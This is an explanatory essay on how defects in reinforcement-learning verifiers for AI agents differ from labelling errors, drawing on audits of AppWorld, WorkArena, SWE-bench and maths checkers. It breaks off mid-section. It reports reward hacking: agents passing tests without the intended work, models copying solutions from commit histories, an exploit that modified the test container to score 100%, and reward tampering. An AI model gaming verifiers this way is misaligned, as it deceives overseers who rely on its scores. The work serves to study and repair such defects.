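# Verifier defects in reinforcement learning for AI agents, and how they differ from labelling errors

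## Background: how an agent's run becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to train agents, which are language models that act through software by running code, filling in forms or sending messages. For many agent tasks, a program called the verifier assigns the score. A verifier defect is a fault in the program's code, its tests or the reference it compares attempts against that makes it score some set of attempts wrongly every time.

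Such a fault resembles a labelling error, which is a wrong target on one record of a dataset. How similar the two are depends on where scores come from and how training uses them, so it helps to follow one task through the whole loop.

### From the instruction to the score

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines a task from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. The agent is told to request money through the payment app Venmo from coworkers who have not yet paid their share of a work dinner. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the apps and their databases, so no request reaches a real person. Every attempt starts from the same data.

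The agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a short piece of Python, and the sandbox runs the code and returns the output. Before requesting money, the agent has to find out who ate, who has paid and how much the others owe by calling functions that the simulated apps expose. The full sequence of actions and observations is one run, or trajectory. Runs can be long. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B on AppWorld tasks and allowed each run up to 50 turns.

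When the run ends, the verifier checks the result. For the dinner task, the verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one condition. They check the agent's answer and which database tables changed, confirm that the run neither edited nor deleted an existing payment request, and match each new request to the share its receiver owes. The benchmark's reference solution sends three requests and passes. A run that made mistakes for thirty turns and then recovered scores the same as one that went straight to the three requests, if both end with the same answer and database changes.

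The test results must then be combined into one number. The reward can be the fraction of tests that the run passes, or it can be 1 if the run passes every test and 0 otherwise. Pu and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing rule, arguing that partial credit is only a proxy for success and that training would pull the model towards the proxy. The choice mattered little in their single comparison run, where test performance was 1.8 percentage points lower with the fractional reward. Many other developers also reduce the reward to 0 or 1, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that developers do this to limit verifier hacking.

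### Why a program does the scoring

Older methods relied on people. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations and the model learns to reproduce them. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is hard to obtain enough good demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains with those predictions as its reward.

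*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics, warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough once the language model has changed, and it tried retraining the reward model during training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) stopped using neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them took computing power and complicated the pipeline. Instead, it checked mathematical answers by rule and ran generated programs against test cases.

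*Tulu 3* (2024) had by then named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. On grade-school mathematics, using the verification function alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's scores. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), replacing the reward model removes the subjectivity of preference judgments, the cost of collecting them and the need to train a reward model.

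The number of runs is also a practical reason to score agents with a program. At every training step, Pu and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 runs. Over 90 steps, that comes to roughly 259,000 runs of up to 50 turns each. Annotators could hardly read them all without delaying training, whereas a program can query the final databases after each run.

Developers also thought programs were hard to fool. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This is partly right, since a test suite runs the same comparison however persuasively the agent writes. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), who surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*, object that a verifier is itself a program with failure modes. Even *Tulu 3* reported overoptimisation under verifiable rewards, with the model's average score across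 benchmarks typically falling as training moved it further from its starting point.

### Score and success

For any run, let T be 1 if the agent did what the task's designer intended and 0 if it did not, and let V be the verifier's score. A false positive is a failed run that the verifier passes (V = 1, T = 0). A false negative is a successful run that it rejects (V = 0, T = 1). The average of V over the runs that the model produces is the verifier reward, which training maximises. The average of T is the true reward, the score that a faultless verifier would give. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

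verifier reward − true reward = share of runs that are false positives − share of runs that are false negatives

A gap of zero therefore does not prove that the verifier is sound. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, and the verifier rejects five of these and passes five of the failures. Both averages are 0.30, even though ten verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi, like most of the literature, compute error rates within each class. In this example, the false-positive rate is 5 of the 70 failed runs, or 7%, and the false-negative rate is 5 of the 30 successful runs, or 17%.

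Nobody observes T directly at scale, so experiments on verifier errors generally need a proxy for it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tracks this same gap during optimisation, uses a stricter verifier and describes it as a working proxy, not a proof of correctness.

T also depends on what we decide the task includes. Abrich counts a run as correct only if the requested change happens and everything else stays as it was. An agent that sends the last payment request twice makes the requested change but also adds an extra request. AppWorld's tests pass that run because none of them counts the new requests, so by Abrich's definition it is a false positive. Someone who cared only that every debtor received a request would call it a success.

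False negatives can come from outside the verifier's logic. If a server kills a run for reasons unrelated to the agent and the system records a 0, a run that was going well counts as a failure. Pu and colleagues discard such runs before scoring. They keep the 0 when the agent caused the breakdown, for instance by entering an infinite loop.

Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the task's designer intended. The term covers deliberate cheating, but a model can also hack its reward without intent or knowledge of the verifier's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated reward feedback is enough, because training samples some runs, scores them, and makes the rewarded ones more frequent.

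### From scores to a change in the weights

A raw score of 1 says little by itself. On an easy task it is routine, and on a hard one it is rare and informative. Training procedures therefore compare each score with a baseline. PPO, an older algorithm common in RLHF, trains an additional network to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and takes the average score of those attempts as the baseline. The runs of one task whose rewards GRPO compares form a group. Each run receives an advantage:

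A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the run's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

If two runs in a group of eight pass the dinner task, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each passing run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing run gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

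The score is the only fact about a run that enters this formula. Suppose one of the two passing runs is the one with the repeated payment request, and compare the advantages with those that a verifier enforcing both of Abrich's conditions would have produced:

| Run | What the agent did | Score from the actual tests | Advantage | Score from a faultless verifier | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
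| 1 | sent the three requests | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +2.65 |
| 2 | sent the three requests, then repeated the last | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 to 8 | failed the task | 0 | −0.58 each | 0 | −0.38 each |

The missing check turns a penalty for run 2 into a reward and reduces the reward for run 1. The duplicate and the correct run receive the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the duplicate. Abrich concludes that training on this reward would neither correct an agent that sends duplicates nor push an agent towards sending them.

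The training procedure next changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For every run it computes the direction in weight space that would make the model's own words and code in that run more probable, and it multiplies this direction by the run's advantage. Leaving out refinements, the update is proportional to

Σ over runs i of Aᵢ × Σ over tokens t of ∇ log π(token t of run i, given everything before it)

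where π is the probability that the model assigns and a token is a word or a fragment of one. A positive advantage makes the run's tokens more likely, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. Pu and colleagues count only the tokens that the model wrote, not the output of the sandbox, and add a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Within a run every token carries the same advantage, so a pointless lookup in turn 3 of a passing run gains as much as the payment request in turn 20. The updated model then produces the next batch of runs.

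If all eight runs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. When runs succeed independently with probability p, a group of n runs contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5%, that is 34% for groups of eight and 81% for groups of 32, which is why Pu and colleagues used the larger size. They also point out that a lone success among n runs receives an advantage of √(n − 1), or about 5.6 in a group of 32, while each failure receives the negative reciprocal, about −0.18. The successful run therefore dominates the group's update, even if the verifier was wrong to pass it.

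### What a label is, for comparison

In supervised learning a dataset consists of records, each with an input x and a target y. The target is the label. It might be the word "spam" on an e-mail, or, for a language model, the response that a person wrote to a prompt. For the dinner task a record could pair the instruction with a demonstration of the right calls. Training lowers the average loss over the N records:

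loss = −(1/N) × Σ over records j of log π(yⱼ given xⱼ)

Each record contributes one term to the sum. If an annotator's demonstration requests money from a coworker who has already paid, that record's term pulls the model towards a wrong response, but the other N − 1 terms are unaffected. Even if training passes over the dataset several times, the record has the same wrong target each time.

*DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in one common form, as the gradient of a log-probability times a coefficient. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of examples and a coefficient of 1, while in GRPO the current model generates the examples and the coefficient depends on the reward. The verifier therefore grades new attempts throughout training. In the training run of Pu and colleagues, the tests for a single task graded about 2,880 attempts (32 at each of 90 steps), and the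 model that made the later attempts had already learned from the verdicts on the earlier ones.

The tests that supply training rewards are often also used to evaluate agents. AppWorld's verifiers both supply rewards and determine the success rates that developers publish, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the same double use for programs that check mathematical answers. In robotics, *No Free Checker* (2026) lists four uses of a verifier: selecting training data, ranking policies, supplying rewards and approving actions at run time. An error in the verifier affects all four uses, and in each it looks like a correct result.

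A wrong label affects one record, whereas a verifier defect affects every run that reaches it, and training can make those runs more common. If the same score is also used for evaluation, the evaluation won't reveal the problem, because it also counts the wrongly rewarded runs as successes. The following sections check these three claims against theory and experiments, including experiments in which a faulty verifier did little harm.

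## What verifier defects look like in agent tasks, and how common they are

### What counts as a verifier defect

A defect's blind spot is the set of runs that the verifier scores wrongly because of that defect. In the dinner task, the blind spot contains the runs in which the agent sends the three correct payment requests and then repeats one. Grading such a run again gives the same wrong pass.

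In a flaky environment, by contrast, a timeout or a crashed server can fail a run that would have passed an hour later. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) graded each run three times on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and dropped two tasks whose verdicts changed. An environment can also break permanently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls in AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web. An agent that cannot get past a CAPTCHA does fail the task, so its score of 0 is accurate, even though no agent could have earned a 1.

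Ambiguous instructions are harder to distinguish from verifier defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from that benchmark, where agents have to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. One task describes a single bug, in which a function that computes modular roots misses one of them. The developers' original change addressed this bug and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

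Some tests check for behaviour that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's first audit called these tests "wide", while its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* classifies such cases as underspecified prompts. The effect on training is the same under either name, because the verifier rejects every run that does only what the description asked. An instruction with two reasonable readings doesn't cause this problem if the verifier accepts both.

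A wrong reference answer is a verifier defect only if the verifier checks runs against it. If a task includes a faulty sample solution that no test uses, it may mislead people who study the task, but it doesn't affect any scores.

An agent can also tamper with its reward by altering the verifier, for instance by changing the tests. Abrich excludes reward tampering and considers only what an agent can do through a benchmark's normal actions, such as sending a payment request twice. When tampering works, the tests may have been sound until the agent changed them, in which case the fault lies in the setup that gave the agent access to them.

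### Five kinds of defect

Some verifiers lack a check that the task requires. Zhang and colleagues describe an example from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which each task has its own evaluation program. In one data-processing task, the program compares five totals but doesn't check whether each transaction is assigned to the right customer. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

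Other verifiers check too much. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The project's developers put part of their solution into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description never mentions the name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails before the tests start. Such defects can stay hidden until somebody grades an unusual but correct run. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of a tolerance that turns out to be too strict only when a correct output arrives in a different order.

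A verifier can also rely on a wrong reference. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and it warns of reference implementations that violate their own specification. If the task is to prove such an implementation correct, every honest attempt fails. These errors can pass type-checking, builds and human review, and may become apparent only when an agent attempts the proof. *Vero* therefore accepts a machine-checked proof that the task is faulty.

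A leaked answer has the opposite effect, because it lets an agent pass without doing the intended work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The tests can still judge the copied code accurately, and the pass is a false positive only because the designer wanted the agent to work out the solution itself.

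Leaked information can also help a model pass over-strict tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for, so they reject working solutions from anyone who doesn't know its name. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

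The remaining defects are in the shared harness, the software that runs all the tasks of a benchmark and collects the evidence for grading. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a tool in a clinical benchmark that reports writing a record but never writes it, and the grader accepts that report as evidence. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, because the agent did call the tool.

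A fault in the harness can affect many more tasks than a fault in one task's tests. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It worked because the official verifier ran its tests in a container that the agent could modify, then accepted the test output.

### The fourth payment request

The defect in AppWorld's dinner task is much smaller. Suppose, to invent some figures, that Ana still owes $20, Ben $25 and Cara $30. The correct run adds three rows to the table of payment requests. The tests then turn the new rows into a dictionary, a data structure that holds one value for each key. The key is the receiver and the value is the amount:

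Ana: 20, Ben: 25, Cara: 30

They compare this dictionary with the shares that the coworkers owe, and the two match.

Suppose the agent sends Cara's request again, perhaps because it wasn't sure the first one went through. The table has four new rows, and Cara receives a second request and notification. But the dictionary can't hold two entries for Cara, so the third and fourth rows share one. The dictionary is still Ana 20, Ben 25, Cara 30, and the run passes all four tests. A request to someone who owed nothing would have added a fourth name and broken the match. Two more AppWorld tasks share this template and change only who ate and what each person owes, and their tests miss the repeated request as well.

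In the theory of program specification, Abrich's two conditions for a correct run are called the postcondition and the frame condition. The postcondition covers the requested change, here a request for the right amount to each coworker who still owes money. The frame condition restricts all other changes and rules out extra copies of a requested record. The dictionary comparison enforces the postcondition but only part of the frame condition. This mistake is easy to make because the instruction describes what the agent should change and little or nothing else about the database.

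Abrich searched for such gaps by adapting mutation testing, in which software engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its test suite catches them. He planted faults in a correct run to see whether the verifier would catch them. He started from the benchmark's reference solution and made one edit by hand that left out some work, changed a requested value or added something nobody had asked for. He then executed the edited run from a fresh start and let the verifier grade it.

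Abrich counted a pass as a false positive only if a separate check confirmed the unwanted effect, because some edits change nothing. Liking a song twice, for example, leaves a single like. The check inspected the application's state before each verdict. In AppWorld, it read counters that increase with every row a run adds, changes or removes.

He audited 48 AppWorld tasks, three from each of 16 templates. When he repeated the last write of the correct run, 39 of the 48 runs passed. In 33 of these, the repeat added no counted write. The other six were confirmed false positives. Three were the dinner tasks, and in the other three the agent queued the same song twice. The song tests had the same weakness because they compare sets of songs, and a set ignores repeats. The tests for three other templates rejected the repeat, which also changed the data in those tasks.

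The verifiers in both AppWorld and WorkArena, the other benchmark in the audit, checked the postcondition well. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the nine passes were harmless because the field Abrich left out already held the requested value by default. He also gave the verifiers 118 correct runs of tasks that differed from the requested one in a single parameter, such as the recipient or the amount, and they rejected all of them.

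### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena gives agents office tasks in a browser, such as filling in an incident form in the business software ServiceNow. Its form verifier includes a frame check. A script in the page monitors the fields that the task does not mention and sets a flag if one changes, and a run with the flag set scores 0. However, the flag is stored in the page, so it is usually lost when the agent submits the form and a new page loads.

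Abrich compared pairs of runs in which one run filled only the requested fields and the other also filled an extra field. The verifier, called once after submission, passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs, so the 36 extra-field runs are confirmed false positives. They cover 12 fields in two form templates, with three runs for each field. Another 48 scheduled pairs produced no usable result, mostly because WorkArena assigned new serial numbers that broke the comparison. In the rest, the extra field was hidden or locked.

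Running the verifier after every field entry helped only partly in a further experiment on the same 12 fields. It caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. Among the runs that filled it last, the verifier caught the four where the field was a drop-down menu but gave full reward to all eight where it was a text field or a link to another record. Abrich thinks it missed those eight because the browser reports a change to such a field only when the user leaves it, which here happens when the user clicks the submit button, just before the page and its flag disappear.

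### Repairing the two verifiers

The repairs were short. For the dinner task, Abrich added one assertion to a copy of the tests, requiring exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owed a share. For the song task, the repaired test required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed the six correct runs. In WorkArena, a copy of the verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

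A repair can also make the tests reject good solutions. Abrich had 17 older agent runs on four of the six AppWorld tasks. The original tests had passed 13 of them, and the repaired tests passed the same 13. One of these runs had also started playing music, which nobody had requested, and neither version of the tests detected this. The count assertion fixes one gap in the frame condition, but others remain.

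None of these numbers estimates how common such defects are. Abrich did not choose the templates at random, and he wrote every edit after reading the verifiers' source code, so he looked where he expected to find defects. Tasks from the same template also nearly always get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld false positives come from two defects. However, he cites one independent result that is consistent with his. Sun altered correct final states in three agent benchmarks, and the official evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations; the ten they missed were all side effects.

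### How often auditors find defects

The largest audits by a developer come from OpenAI. SWE-bench Verified had already been cleaned up in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three experts per task, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the `get_annotation` case. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

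OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents ran tests and read the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Perhaps missing checks are hard to agree on because a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that nobody may have submitted yet.

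For each task, Zhang and colleagues built runs that they knew to be right or wrong and executed the official verifier on them. They counted a defect only if the verifier returned the wrong verdict.

| Benchmark | What the auditors gave the verifier | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' Last Exam | right and wrong solutions, written after reading the verifier's source | 27 of 82 (33%) |
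| τ²-bench (customer service) | the reference solution with a step missing or an argument changed, and a run that does nothing | 57 of 146 (39%) |
| DeepSWE (coding) | the reference patch without one block of its changes | 36 of 106 (34%) |
| MCP-Atlas (graded by a language model) | a correct paraphrase of the reference answer | 47 of 500 (9%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | damaged versions of the reference result | 6 of 33 (18%) |
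| TB-Science 0.1 | damaged versions of the reference result | 3 of 39 (8%) |

The τ²-bench figure combines two problems. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an idle run but accepted at least one near-miss, a run that was almost right. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. On the other 24 tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of these tasks, there is no other check, so the agent gets full marks.

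The DeepSWE count rests on the assumption that a patch with a block missing must be incomplete. The authors did not apply this assumption to single lines, because at least 18 of the 50 patches that still passed with one line removed had lost only a comment or documentation.

MCP-Atlas uses one language model to judge all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same input twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. They list this inconsistency as a defect too, but it is closer to a flaky environment, since the judge doesn't repeat the error every time.

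In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang classify coding agents' failures by cause. Their taxonomy separates agent failures, where the agent got the task wrong, from task defects such as ambiguous specifications, flaky tests and broken environments. Human annotators applied it consistently, reaching a κ of 0.929 on a software engineering benchmark (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A version of the paper that covers two benchmarks, with 158 annotated cases, reports that the rate of task defects varied significantly between the benchmarks.

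Hu and colleagues also built AutoTriage, an agent that investigates a failed run by executing code and reading error logs. In its best configuration it reached a κ of 0.833. Weaker models consistently attributed too many failures to the task and explained away the agent's mistakes with plausible reasons. Developers who used such a model to clean their training data would discard failures that the agent should have learned from.

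### Why the rates are not comparable

These rates run from 8% to 59%, and much of the spread comes from how the auditors chose which tasks to examine. OpenAI's 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the 16% is a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 in this audit. Zhang and colleagues report auditing 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the reference solution didn't work in their setup for half of them. The six defects they found are 9% of the 66 tasks and 18% of the 33 they could test.

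Other studies count verdicts or construction rounds instead of tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* sampled fail verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong. The evaluator was at fault in 10.7% of the sampled verdicts, and broken tasks in 4.7%. *ProbeAgent* (2026) counted rounds of task construction before release. In 565 of 1,451 rounds, reviewers found a shortcut that would have earned the reward without the intended work. The usual sanity check, which runs the reference solution and an empty attempt, would have missed these shortcuts because neither run uses them.

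The tasks auditors choose to examine also determine which kind of error they can find. If they pick tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did in February, they will mostly find tests that are too strict. A test that is too lenient lets the model pass, so the task never enters the sample. An earlier audit that Zhang and colleagues cite looked for tests that accept wrong patches and found them in 26 of the same 500 tasks. Their own method relies heavily on wrong solutions, and in Agents' Last Exam it produced 91 findings of leniency and 29 of excessive strictness. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in its suite of tasks on reviving old software. Of the 28 verifier defects found during construction and auditing, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. I don't think anyone can say which error is more common in general without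 an audit that samples both passes and failures.

Audits also differ in how much proof they require before counting a defect. In Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor reported 723 suspected defects, and 158 survived a second AI agent's attempt to refute them. The researchers executed counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36, in 27 tasks. If they had also counted suspected defects that survived but had no executable counterexample, the number of defective tasks would have risen from 27 to 62, out of 82. AI auditors also miss defects. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, an agent based on GPT-5.4 identified the correct cause of only about 35% to 60% of the defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged.

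Many audits count verifier defects together with other faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 31%, but this count includes faulty instructions and environments that had changed since release. The lower figure of 18% for Terminal-Bench 4.0 does not show that the benchmark improved, because the tasks, the method and the definition of a defect all differ.

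A defective task may also produce few wrong scores, since agents first have to make the mistake that the verifier misses. AppWorld's developers released 8,190 runs from 2024, and Abrich searched them for duplicates like the fourth payment request. Of the 249 runs that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and in at least six of these the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed anyway, nine of them on a test that did count the requests. These runs come from other AppWorld tasks, so it is still unknown how often agents send the fourth request in the dinner task.

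## How a verifier defect differs from a wrong label

The argument that a verifier defect differs in kind from a wrong label has five premises:

1. A wrong label belongs to one record of a dataset.
2. A verifier is a function, and training applies it to every run.
3. If the verifier misjudges one kind of run, it misjudges that kind every time.
4. Errors that repeat do not average out, however many runs training collects.
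5. The model produces the runs, so what it learns affects how often the error occurs.

A wrong label affects one example, while a faulty verifier gives a wrong score to every run in its blind spot. In the dinner task, those are the runs with a duplicate payment request. The verifier scores the other runs correctly, so it is an overstatement to say that a faulty verifier makes every score wrong.

### How many scores a fault can reach

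Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 tasks, with eight runs of each task per pass and ten passes. The verifier then gives 1,000 × 8 × 10 = 80,000 scores. How many of them a fault can reach depends on where it sits:

| Fault | Tasks it affects | Scores exposed to it | Share of all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong reference answer for one task | 1 | 80 | 0.1% |
| missing check in a template that generates 50 tasks | 50 | 4,000 | 5% |
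| fault in the shared harness | 1,000 | 80,000 | 100% |

Supervised training that makes ten passes over 1,000 records computes 10,000 loss terms. One wrong label affects ten of them, which is also 0.1%. So a wrong reference answer affects no larger a share of the training run than a wrong label does. Template and harness faults affect a larger share because many tasks use the same code.

The table counts exposed scores, and most of these may still be right. Suppose the reference answer to a task is 42 but the correct answer is 40. A run that answers 40 gets 0 when it should get 1, and a run that answers 42 gets 1 when it should get 0, but a run that answers 37 correctly gets 0. For the faulty template, if 2% of the runs reach the blind spot, 80 of the 4,000 scores are wrong. If 50% reached it, 2,000 would be wrong, even with the same verifier.

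The number of wrong scores a verifier defect causes does not determine how much harm it does. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) put defects back into verified web tasks and retrained an agent on each version. It found a clear mismatch between how common a defect was and how much it reduced the agent's success rate.

### The same mistake every time

Programs that check mathematical answers give the clearest evidence that verifier errors repeat, because researchers can construct answers they know to be right or wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* did this for four checkers. One compares an answer with the reference first as text, then as a number, then as a symbolic expression. The numerical stage allows a relative difference of 0.01%, so the checker rejects 5,001 when the reference is 5,000, a difference of 0.02%, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, a difference of exactly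 0.01%.

The audit gave this checker 1,287 answers that were off by one. It rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of large reference answers in the test, and doesn't describe the checker's error rate on either group. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

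The verifier's 0.01% tolerance is hard to exploit, because a model can hardly get that close to the correct answer without solving most of the problem. But a model that always counts one item too many would get full reward on questions with large answers, where the error falls within the tolerance, and none on the others.

The same audit measured wrong rejections with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct result. It rewrote correct answers without changing their value, for instance by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a false negative. The whole audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 rewriting rules and collected 307,420 verdicts. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Without the synthetic references the audit added, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

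These errors were also concentrated in a few kinds of answer. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of one widely used checker in its default configuration. A model that habitually ends its answers with a full stop could fail repeatedly under such a checker. The three-stage checker could not parse 12.7% of the equivalent answers, so it returned no verdict on them, but it was right about all the others. The audit doesn't show how often models write answers in these forms, and it involved no training.

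Agent tasks have the same kind of error. Abrich points out that when a template's tests ignore a side effect, they grade every run of that template with the same omission. He did not measure how this affects training.

Many experiments with faulty rewards lack this repetition. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and deliberately corrupted the test results. In one version of the experiment, they inverted the results for all runs of a task at once, with a fixed probability, and made a new random draw each time training returned to the task. At a probability of 10%, a given task would be affected in about one pass out of ten, whereas a wrong reference answer stays wrong in all ten. They say that these controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

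### When errors average out

Suppose training collects 1,000 failed runs of one kind. If the verifier passes failed runs at random 10% of the time, they score about 0.1 on average. If it also rejects 10% of successful runs at random, those average about 0.9. Successful runs still rank above failed ones, and more runs make both averages more precise. But if the failed runs fall in a blind spot, the verifier passes them all, so they average 1, and more runs of the same kind would also score 1.

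Work on label noise spells out what has to hold for errors to cancel. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study classifiers that sort examples into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. They assume that each label may flip independently of the others, with a probability that depends only on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the share of spam that carries the label "legitimate" and ρ₋ the share of legitimate mail that carries the label "spam". For a message labelled spam, they replace the ordinary loss with

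[(1 − ρ₋) × loss if spam − ρ₊ × loss if legitimate] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For a message labelled legitimate, the two classes swap places in the formula. Averaged over the random flips, the new loss equals the loss under the true labels.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose ρ₊ is 0.2, ρ₋ is 0.1, and the classifier's loss on a spam message is 0.2 under the label "spam" and 1.6 under "legitimate". The corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.6) / 0.7 = −0.2 if the label is right and (0.8 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.8 if it is wrong. The label is right with probability 0.8, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.2, which equals the loss under the true label. On a synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

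The numerical checker violates the assumption about error rates because its error rate depends on the size of the number. It wrongly accepts 0% of off-by-one answers below 10,000 and 100% of those at 10,000 or above. A developer who corrected the scores using the average error rate of 16% would correct too much on small numbers and far too little on large ones.

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random label error, even without a method that corrects for it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data with up to 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one. At the 100-to-1 ratio, a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. About 11 of every 101 training labels were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance.

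Rolnick and colleagues suggest that within a batch, the random labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all pull the same way. The network still needs more clean examples as the share of random labels grows. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean examples with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong classes. Performance held up as long as the correct label remained the most common one for each class, even by a small margin. A verifier's blind spot violates this condition, because the verifier never gives the correct verdict there. The errors they tested could depend on an image's class but not on the individual image, and they stress that none came from an adversary.

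*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same distinction for rewards. Most reinforcement learning methods allow for noisy rewards, but a corrupted reward is a harder problem because it may be a biased estimate of the true reward.

### How strongly errors cluster within a group

If the verifier's errors on the runs of one task were independent, comparing each run with the group average would dilute them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested for independence on mathematics problems. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each problem eight times, which gave 24,998 complete groups. Xin then computed the intraclass correlation of the verifier's errors, which is 0 if an error on one answer does not help predict errors on the other seven, and 1 if the verifier always misjudges either all eight answers or none.

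The correlation was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A standard formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective sample size:

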